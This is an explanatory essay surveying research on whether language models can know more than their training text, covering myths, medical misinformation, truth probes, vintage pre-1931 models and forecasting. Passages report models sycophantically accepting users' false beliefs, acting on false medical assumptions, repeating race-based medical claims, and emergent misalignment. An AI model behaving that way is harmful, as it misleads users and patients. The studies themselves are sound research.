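Teachers in most surveys accept between 40 and 60 percent of such statements. The models also judged 16 true statements about the brain correctly 83 to 94 percent of the time, so they weren't simply rejecting everything.

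The bottom row shows that the models usually had the information to correct the teacher. Richter and colleagues attribute the failure to do so to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with what the user believes. But a teacher who asks for lesson ideas hasn't asked whether learning styles exist, and a knowledgeable colleague might also just supply the ideas. The researchers didn't give these requests to people, so the models can't be compared with humans. A base model might also leave the belief uncorrected, but because requests for visual resources are usually followed by visual resources.

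All three models consistently accepted one false statement, that exercises in motor and perceptual coordination improve literacy, even in its plain form. This could happen if few pages in the training text reject the claim, but the study didn't look for the cause.

*Check My Work?* (2025) tested a simpler kind of pressure, in which a student suggests an answer. In GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, the suggestion strongly shifted the probabilities of the answer tokens. The effect tended to be smaller in more capable models.

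Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models about 50 myths from a book that debunks them. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model each accepted 8 percent of the myths, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 22 percent and GPT-4o accepted 24 percent. People accepted 63 percent in one set of human results and 51 percent in another. Every statement was false, so a model that always said "false" would have scored perfectly.

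They also had a model write a passage supporting each myth, then gave it the passage with the question. Acceptance of the myths rose to 65 percent for Llama 3.3, 51 percent for Gemini and 41 percent for GPT-4o, but was only 4 percent for Llama 4. With a passage refuting the myth, acceptance fell to zero for every model except GPT-4o, which accepted 8 percent. The models could write a persuasive case for either side, as expected after training on both.

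### Answers that correct a mistake and then act on it

An assistant can state the truth and still help the user act on the mistake. *MedRedFlag* (2026) used real health questions that rest on false assumptions. GPT-5 addressed 88 percent of the false assumptions, but it also accommodated 73 percent. A reply might explain that onions don't shorten a fever and then describe how to slice them. GPT-5 graded its own answers for these figures, and they were nearly the same, 92 and 74 percent, when Claude Opus 4.5 did the grading.

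Assistants may also repeat false claims from documents they are given. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026), researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai analysed more than a million prompts across nine models. They found that the models could repeat false medical claims placed in realistic hospital notes or social media discussions. Hospital notes are usually reliable, so a false claim inside one is hard to catch.

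Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes a related failure, in which models complied with illogical medical requests even though they had the information needed to challenge them. The problem in these studies is at least partly how the models respond to requests, so more medical knowledge alone wouldn't fix it.

### False claims about race in medicine

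Some misconceptions are common among professionals too. Hoffman and colleagues found that half of the White medical trainees they studied held false ideas about how Black and White bodies differ, and that those trainees rated a Black patient's pain lower. Text written by doctors, a good source by most measures, may therefore contain these errors.

*Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) put nine questions to four commercial models, five times each, and found that every model repeated some false race-based claims. Medical Economics' *AI's race-based medical advice could harm patients* reports that all four gave sound answers to "How do you calculate lung capacity?" When the question was how to calculate it "for a Black man", every model made false racial claims, according to The Stanford Daily's *AI models propagate false race-based medical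 information, Stanford researchers find* (2023). GPT-4 gave a normal value 10 to 15 percent lower than for White people. Most pages that mention race next to lung capacity probably discuss such an adjustment, so the added words made the false answer more likely.

The most recent study, Young and Matthews (2026), *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found no such effect in a different task. It gave models the same cases of acute pain and changed only the patient's race and sex, stated outright or suggested by a name. The larger of its two experiments tested 17 models in 24 configurations. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a reliable difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Every difference in rated pain was equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had shown differences between groups in an earlier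 study that used some of the same cases.

Young and Matthews measured decisions about opioids less precisely, and their smaller study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The models also differed widely in the treatment they chose. One configuration gave the White male reference patient the high opioid dose in 6 percent of responses, and another did so in 93 percent. A model can therefore treat patients equally and still treat them incorrectly. The result also doesn't show why the bias of the early models disappeared, since developers have changed both the training text and the post-training. The researchers used names because post-training may teach a model to be careful when a prompt mentions race, but a model could react to names in the same way.

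### Counts and stereotypes

Statistics about society are well suited to a direct test, because a census or register supplies a count and many people guess it badly. Suppose 12 percent of a country's residents were born abroad, but people typically guess 25 percent. A model could learn 12 from official tables and 25 from conversation, and use either figure depending on what it is writing.

A similar experiment at Flinders University had models write stories instead of giving numbers. According to HospiMedica's *Study Reveals Persistent Race and Gender Bias in Medical AI Models*, researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 descriptions of fictional patients with common conditions, then compared the patients' race and gender with known patterns of who gets each disease. Flinders University's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine* reports that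 both models frequently reproduced stereotypes.

Teaching cases often present the patient a doctor would expect, so a model that predicts them well will learn their writers' habits. It could still give the correct prevalence when asked. Asking the same models for the percentage, and comparing both that answer and their stories with the register, would show whether they have learned the wrong prevalence or only get it wrong when writing stories.

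### What a truth probe can show

Researchers have looked for differences between what a model represents internally and what it outputs. One tool is a truth probe, a linear probe trained to separate true from false statements, using simple statements whose truth or falsity nobody disputes. Researchers can then apply the probe to other statements, including ones that fine-tuning has trained the model to output as true.

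Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, did this with models playing ten historical people, including Darwin, and five typical figures from various periods. For each character, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through a substance called the aether. They scaled the probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

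After fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character 98 percent of the time. But the average score of the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, to 0.43, while statements that were true both then and now scored 0.86.

The model's behaviour under pressure was consistent with the probe results. The researchers began a conversation in which the model had already asserted one of the old beliefs, then asked "Are you sure?" and added that many experts disagreed. The model defended the false belief 14 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for true statements that the character would have accepted. It often withdrew the claim while staying in character, like the actress in Yudkowsky's analogy.

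More intensive training had larger effects. Open Character Training teaches a model a written description of a character in several stages, including exercises in which the model describes itself. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, also misbehaves in unrelated areas.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score of false statements | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
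|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a role | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable, because its probe score covers claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, while the other two columns cover a wider set of statements. Still, the table shows that similar behaviour can go with different amounts of internal change. Open Character Training made the model defend false beliefs about as often as emergent misalignment did, but shifted the probe score less than half as much.

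Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model takes it to be true. Their figures give some reason for this worry, because the old beliefs scored about 0.38 even before the training raised them by 0.05 to 0.43. That is far above ordinary falsehoods, and such beliefs sound plausible and appear in many old books. However, the direction in the network's activity that separated the old beliefs from false claims the character would have rejected was almost unrelated to the truth direction. Statements with higher probe scores were also more likely to survive a challenge, though the correlation was only 0.21.

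The probe's results also depend on the layer. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on plain text and tested on statements in chat format did no better than chance in layers 24 to 30, but worked well at layer 56.

Even a perfect probe of this kind would measure what the model represents, not what is true. The facts and the usual claim agree on all of the probe's training statements, so it can't learn to distinguish "true" from "what informed writers usually say". If a model were trained only on folklore about fevers, its probe would probably score the onion cure as true. Llama was also trained on a great deal of modern science that contradicts Darwin's contemporaries. The experiment therefore shows that a model can output one thing and represent another, but it doesn't test beliefs that most of the training text shares.

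### What post-training rewards

Post-training can bring out an answer that the base model already had. In the earlier Alpaca experiment, for example, fine-tuning on some TruthfulQA answers made the model more truthful on unrelated questions. *New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* draws a similar inference from the finding that base models scored well below assistants that did equally well on general tests of knowledge and mathematics.

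Whether post-training favours the informed answer depends on who judges the answers. Developers often train the reward function on raters' choices between pairs of answers, then train the model to score higher while staying close to its earlier behaviour. In an idealised version of this method, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer against a wrong one by

(q / (1 − q))^k

where q is the share of raters who prefer the correct answer, and k is larger the harder training pushes for a high score. Suppose that a base model gives "no" a probability of 27.5 percent on the onion question and that k is 5. If 70 percent of raters prefer "no", its probability rises to 96 percent. If only 30 percent do, it falls to 0.5 percent. The base model is the same in both cases, and so is its information about fevers.

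Raters can look things up, and developers can hire specialists, so q needn't match public opinion. But a panel that resembled the British teachers in the survey would reward the learning-styles myth. Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them, which could explain some of the sycophancy in the teacher experiment. However, *Check My Work?* notes that researchers still debate what causes sycophancy.

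Scoring a task with a checkable result doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. A program can check a sum or run code, and a developer can compare a forecast of a patient's temperature with the hospital record. For a question such as whether onions shorten a fever, a developer needs either trial results or an answer key, and whoever writes the key may share the misconception. An outside researcher who checked 100 of TruthfulQA's questions disagreed with 7 percent of the answers, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of those disagreements were mistakes.

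Practice on checkable tasks may still help a model with other questions, for instance by teaching it to compare evidence before it answers. But only the checkable tasks reward it for doing this. A model could learn to reason carefully about code and still write lesson plans for visual learners.

### Where the gains came from

Later models could be giving better answers because of grounded text, corrections written by experts, or post-training. The gap between base models and assistants suggests that post-training accounts for part of the gain. It can't explain the whole gain, since base models also improved with size.

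Published corrections are the simplest explanation for that remainder. Each TruthfulQA answer came with a source, such as a Wikipedia page, and Koopman and Zuccon took their 50 myths from a book written to refute them. People who design such tests need to know the right answer, so they choose myths that somebody has already debunked in print. A model can pass by giving those corrections more weight, without learning anything from a table. Koopman and Zuccon suggest that their models may have seen more text refuting the myths than supporting them, but the developers don't publish their training data. Developers also filter that data for quality, which probably raises the share of corrections. Some corrections help less than others. The experiments on Negation Neglect found that a warning around a false story did little to stop a model from adopting it.

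These studies neither show nor rule out that grounded text played a part. Separating the explanations requires changing one kind of text at a time. For example, researchers could pretrain four copies of a model on the same collection, including the folklore about onions, with or without trial records and with or without pages that state the correct answer in words. The table shows the answer expected from each copy if only one of these kinds of text matters.

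| Text about onions, besides the folklore | If only corrections matter | If only records matter |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections and records | Right | Right |
| Corrections | Right | Wrong |
| Records | Wrong | Right |
| Neither | Wrong | Wrong |

The researchers would then give all four copies the same post-training, which should never mention onions or fevers, and ask again. The copy with only the records matters most. If it answers correctly before post-training, it could already state what it had learned from the records. If it is wrong before and right afterwards, while the copy with neither kind of text stays wrong, the records supplied the knowledge and post-training taught the model to state it. If post-training corrects both copies equally, it has probably taught them to doubt folk remedies in general, and the records contributed nothing.

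Researchers could also post-train the same base model twice, once with raters who accept the myth and once with raters who reject it, to separate the raters' influence from the text's. Koopman and Zuccon propose a simpler version of the pretraining experiment, in which researchers would further train the open model OLMo 2 on text that supports or refutes particular myths.

The hardest part is removing the corrections from the training text. A search for "onion" would miss a page that says no folk remedy shortens a fever, and a model could infer from that page alone that onions don't. A cut-off date is more reliable, because a vintage model, trained only on text written before a chosen date, can't have read corrections published later.

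## Tests on questions that the training text did not answer

To see whether models can get further than the people they learned from, as the bat-farmer story suggests they might, researchers have tested vintage models on later discoveries and current models on unpublished experimental results. The models can't have copied these answers from their training text.

A model that answers such a question correctly may have learned from records something that no writer had noticed, or it may have combined pieces of the answer that different writers had already stated. Both abilities are useful, but only the first would show that grounded text can teach a model more than its writers knew.

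### A model that stops at 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest published vintage model, talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters. It was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Levine and colleagues also trained a twin of the same design, with the same amount of computation, on modern web pages. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, partly because many of the questions concern things that nobody knew in 1930. Leaving out those questions roughly halved the gap. The two models scored about the same on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

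To test how well talkie could anticipate events, the researchers measured its loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. A model that could predict later developments from those of the 1920s should show a smaller rise. But some of the rise must come from new words such as "television", so the loss reflects vocabulary as well as foresight.

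In a second test, the researchers asked a series of vintage models and their twins to write programs in Python, a language that dates from 1991. They gave each model a few example programs in the prompt and 100 attempts at each new problem. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than their twins, although larger vintage models did slightly better than smaller ones. The vintage models' correct programs were all single lines or small changes to an example. Given a function that moves each letter five places along the alphabet, talkie wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. No writer in 1930 had seen Python, but many had explained that subtraction undoes addition, so talkie was applying an old idea in a new setting.

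### How later text gets in

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie names Franklin Roosevelt and lists laws he signed. It can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered out documents containing phrases that looked too modern, but some modern text got through. A file may have the wrong date, or an old book may include a modern introduction or footnotes.

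In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens dated 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98 percent of the tokens came from books in Harvard's library. The model still had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to long-running series. The library's records gave the year each series began, so later volumes passed the date filter.

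The same researchers asked several vintage models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. A modern model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged whether each answer showed knowledge of the event beyond what the question revealed. The table shows results for three of the vintage models after post-training.

| Model | Parameters | Last year of text | Knew events before the cutoff | Knew events after the cutoff |
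|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The last column is only weak evidence that no later text leaked. A model that can't describe four out of five events it should have read about will also fail to describe most events that leaked. When the judge also required the right year, talkie scored zero on later events, even though it can say who was president in 1936. Luo and colleagues add that the test can't detect leaked attitudes. It would also miss a leaked page of physics that contained no dates, which could ruin an experiment on scientific discovery.

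Old print causes a different problem, because the software that converts scanned pages to text makes mistakes. In talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City becomes the "Emerald Cit4". Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventionally scanned text reached 30 percent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning rules raised this to 70 percent. Newer AI transcription makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts.

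Scanning errors probably damage grounded text the most. A reader can correct "Cit4" from the rest of the sentence, but can't tell from a fever chart that the scanning program misread a 38 as a 36.

Vintage models are also weak. On an easy set of school science questions, TypewriterLM got 43.3 percent right and talkie 55.8 percent, compared with 77.4 percent for a modern model from Alibaba with only 4 billion parameters. On a harder set, TypewriterLM scored 27.9 percent, where guessing among four options would give 25. Part of the gap comes from style. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent and the modern model's fell from 66.2 to 54.0. Still, a model this weak could fail to discover something even if the old text contained enough to discover it. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over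 a trillion tokens of old text, which they think would be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

### Modern models as teachers of old ones

Levine and colleagues took the first examples for talkie's post-training from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded talkie's answers, and training favoured the answers that Claude preferred. Talkie's average grade for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The last stage trained talkie on conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6. After the grading stage, a smaller, earlier version of talkie answered in lists, as present-day assistants often do.

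In the test of historical events, post-training raised the share of pre-cutoff events that talkie showed knowledge of from 8.8 to 53.3 percent. Most of the gain probably comes from talkie learning to answer questions at all. But a grader with knowledge of the next century of scholarship can also favour answers that agree with it. This does no harm when the question is the date of a battle, but it invalidates a test of whether talkie can correct the mistaken beliefs of its own time.

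Luo and colleagues used a stricter method. Every word in their example answers had to come from a passage printed before 1914, apart from a short list of common words such as "the". Claude Opus still wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, and a modern model chose which answers to keep, so the selection reflected judgement from after 1914.

Skipping post-training avoids this, but then the model may not express what it has learned. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model (318 million parameters) only on Classical Chinese, with no post-training. They gave it 92 descriptions of real historical events and 92 of invented ones, such as a Tang emperor ordering a campaign against the Arab Empire. The model's perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of its average loss in bits, was 31.3 for the real events and 74.7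 for the invented ones, a difference in loss of about 1.3 bits per token.

The model's wording did not reflect this difference. It expressed doubt in 3.5 percent of its answers to unfamiliar questions and in 8.3 percent of its answers to familiar ones. In the old books, officials often say "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed reply, and the model had learned the formula. Chen and colleagues call this second finding suggestive, because the figures come from repeated snapshots of one training run. Their invented events also differ from the real ones in how often their phrases appear in old books. The perplexity gap therefore shows that the model tracks what the books record, rather than what happened.

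### GPT-1900 and the new physics

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in February 2026 that researchers train a model on everything written up to 1911 and see whether it finds general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried a similar test with GPT-1900, the smallest model in the table above. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) describes what Hla gave the model and what it wrote in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article that draws on reporting in *Nature*.

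Hla's prompts described observations that physicists could already make, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. For general relativity, he supplied the lift thought experiment. Someone in a closed lift can't tell whether gravity is pulling her down or the lift is accelerating upward, and Einstein built his theory on this. One of the model's answers on the photoelectric effect described light as breaking up into a great many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of its answers failed, because they used phrases that sounded like physics of the period but didn't connect them.

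Even the good answer didn't come from 19th-century text alone. Hla's model description on Hugging Face, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, mentions that the standard GPT-1900 base "includes some post-1900 data" and introduces a version without it. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the models that Hla trained to reason about physics had extra pretraining on physics texts from before 1905. In 1900 Max Planck introduced energy quanta, and in 1904 Hendrik Lorentz published, in English, the equations that special relativity uses, so texts from those years could contain both.

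Luo and colleagues report that GPT-1900 learned to converse from answers that a modern model had written freely, and Hla's training set contained 32,489 such exchanges. Hla then used reinforcement learning, with a program scoring the model's answers. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a task in which the model reads evidence from the photoelectric effect, the radiation of hot bodies or radioactive decay, and has to reason about why the physics it learned fails to explain that evidence. This version scored 0.58 on the physics evaluation, and a later version scored higher. The description doesn't define the scale or give the scoring program's criteria for good reasoning.

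That detail determines what the experiment can show, because a reward can carry modern knowledge even if the model never reads a modern sentence. Suppose that 1 answer in 200 describes light as separate pulses, and that the scoring program prefers those answers because its designer knows that physicists later accepted the idea. Training that multiplies the odds of those answers by 200 would make the idea appear in about half of all answers. The prompt also carries modern knowledge, because Hla could pick, from thousands of odd results in the journals of 1900, the few that turned out to matter.

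### What finding relativity would take

Zahavy (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that no amount of old text would be enough. Zahavy accepts that a modern model could plausibly derive the theorems of general relativity from Einstein's starting assumptions. The difficulty is arriving at those assumptions, because Einstein had too few measurements to infer them from. Zahavy concludes that language models lack a mechanism for inventing new explanations.

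The premise about scarce data is consistent with how little the evidence against Newton's theory would affect a model's loss. The clearest such evidence was that the long axis of Mercury's orbit turned 43 seconds of arc per century more than the theory predicted. That is about 4 seconds in ten years, a fourteenth of a minute, so it hardly shows in an almanac that rounds positions to the minute. A model would therefore save almost no bits by learning the better theory. The conclusion about mechanism is a much stronger claim, and GPT-1900 is too small and too compromised to support it.

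*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules that would remove some of the weaknesses of Hla's setup. An expert committee would choose a historical breakthrough that the candidate system has not seen. The system would then receive a curated collection of everything known up to that point, which it could train on and consult again during the test. If its builders don't know the target in advance, they can't choose prompts or rewards that steer it toward the answer.

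Hiding the names is an easier way to stop a modern model from recalling the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested this on an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. The model was given two rival explanations of the same findings and had to choose the one that reinterpreted them, as relativity reinterpreted Lorentz's theory of the aether. There were five cases, three from history and two invented, with 12 trials each. The model chose correctly in 87 percent of trials with the real names in place, but in only 48 percent when the researchers replaced every name, where guessing would give 50 percent.

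Relativity was the exception. The model scored 100 percent with or without the disguise, because the formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. Excluding relativity, the model was right in only 17 of 48 disguised trials. The paper attributes the higher accuracy on undisguised trials to the model recognising the episode. Recognition can't be the full explanation, because accuracy also fell from 83 to 25 percent on the two invented cases, which the model couldn't have recognised. Meaningful names may have given the model other hints.

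### Beliefs that an age held wrongly

The physics of 1900 resembles the onion question in one way, since the measurements of the time already contradicted what most physicists believed. But Hla put the measurements into the prompt. The harder question is whether a vintage model that has encountered such measurements only in pretraining gives a better answer than people of the period did. Neither Levine and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues report such a test. The historical characters of Sturgeon and colleagues don't provide one either, because the model that played them had been trained on modern science.

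*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in September 2026, has 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question names a setting, such as an American encyclopedia published in 1897, and the best answer is the one that fits that setting. A model would therefore lose marks for saying that an accepted view of the period was false, even if it had worked this out from the tables of the time.

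The benchmark does show how much pretraining text matters. When the researchers scored open models by the probability they gave to each answer, talkie's base model came first. It answered 44.0 percent of the knowledge and inference questions correctly, compared with 34.1 percent for its web-trained twin. After post-training, talkie fell to 25.1 percent. When models had to write their own answers, commercial models did far better than any vintage one.

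A direct test could use continental drift. Alfred Wegener argued in 1912 that the continents had once been joined. Most geologists rejected this until the 1960s, though evidence such as matching fossils on opposite shores of the Atlantic was in print well before 1930. If talkie's output supported drift, it might be repeating Wegener's book, which came out in English in 1924. To check, researchers would have to remove Wegener's work and all discussion of it from the training text, train a new model, and ask both models the same question. If the new model's output still supported drift, the model would have inferred it from the fossil lists and coastlines. At talkie's size, both models would most likely repeat the majority view.

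### Predicting experiments before reading about them

The second approach uses existing models and chooses questions that are too new for their training text to answer. The best-known early example is BrainBench, a 2024 test by Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (not the Luo behind the 1913 model), described in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took abstracts of neuroscience papers from 2023 and made a second version of each with a different finding. A model was correct if it gave the true version the lower perplexity. Language models averaged 81 percent correct and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63 percent. Base models did better than versions trained to chat, so this ability comes from pretraining.

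What the models had learned is less clear. Authors write the background and methods of an abstract after they know the result, so they tend to introduce the ideas that the result will support. A model can use this cue without having learned anything about the brain. The models did much worse when the researchers showed them only the sentences that differed between the two versions, but one would expect this whether they relied on the cue or reasoned properly from the background. The models most likely succeeded on this test because they combined thousands of noisy findings better than one scientist can.

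Also in 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a different kind of question, the results of experiments on opinions. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans and asked GPT-4 to answer as the participants would. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. For unpublished studies, which couldn't have been in the training text, the correlation was 0.90.

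These experiments measure how people respond to a message, and belief-dominated text contains many such responses. As with the poll about onions, a page written by someone with a false belief is good evidence about people who hold it. GPT-4 could predict the surveys well without information about whether any of the respondents were right, so this result doesn't carry over to questions about fevers or rainfall.

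In the natural sciences, the evidence suggests that models do worse on new material. *InquiTree* (2026) tested AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, on research problems taken from 30 papers. All the models except DeepSeek-R1 did clearly worse on papers published after their training text ended. This suggests that part of their success on the older papers came from having read them or work that cited them. But with so few papers, the newer ones may also just have been harder, and the cutoff dates of several models are estimates. *SciPredict*, a benchmark of outcomes from real experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, attributes slow progress partly to earlier tests, saying that those that asked for predictions of results covered only AI research.

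### Models against expert forecasters

Forecasting tournaments apply the same idea to elections, prices and wars. No training text can contain the answer to a question about next month. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier tournaments. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower is better, and always saying 50 percent gives 0.25.

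In October 2025, the superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The institute extrapolated the trend linearly and expected models to match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. That calculation predates every model released in 2026, and a linear trend is a rough guide because the next models may use quite different methods.

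A good score could also come from sources other than pretraining. Some of the prompts in ForecastBench include the current price on a prediction market, so the model starts from the pooled judgement of human traders. Systems with a search engine can read current news, and post-training on past questions can teach a model to avoid extreme probabilities. To isolate pretraining, one would compare a base model with people, giving neither search nor market prices. If the model won, the likely reason would be that it had learned how often each kind of event happens by combining many ordinary reports.

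### Problems that nobody had solved

The clearest cases of models going beyond the written record in 2026 come from mathematics. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) reports that AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September and proved the Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers, in November. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so a model that agreed with them would have been right about the statement. The proof is new, and the program Lean can check it, although human experts don't yet understand it.

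In May 2026, AI refuted a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had put forward 80 years earlier, contradicting what the training text had suggested. Zhang Jiaxin quotes Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the planetary-orbit experiments, who calls the refutation real conceptual progress because the system introduced some small new abstractions. Mullainathan adds that it was still combining ideas from the existing literature. By his account, combining those ideas better was enough to refute something Erdős believed.

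These systems have had long post-training on problems with checkable answers. They try many approaches, using ideas from pretraining, before they settle on one. A proof has to hold at every step, so a wrong guess only delays them.

Other records can sometimes confirm a decoded cipher too. *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 108-year-old unsolved WWI German code for the first time* (Tyson, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra decoded a German radio message from 1918 that no living person had been able to read. The officer who sent the message had known what it said, but the model had to recover this from the coded text and a knowledge of German. The message warned German forces that an English cruiser and an Allied squadron were moving near Crimea. This matches the logs of the cruiser, HMS *Canterbury*, and a ship's log is about as grounded as a text can be.
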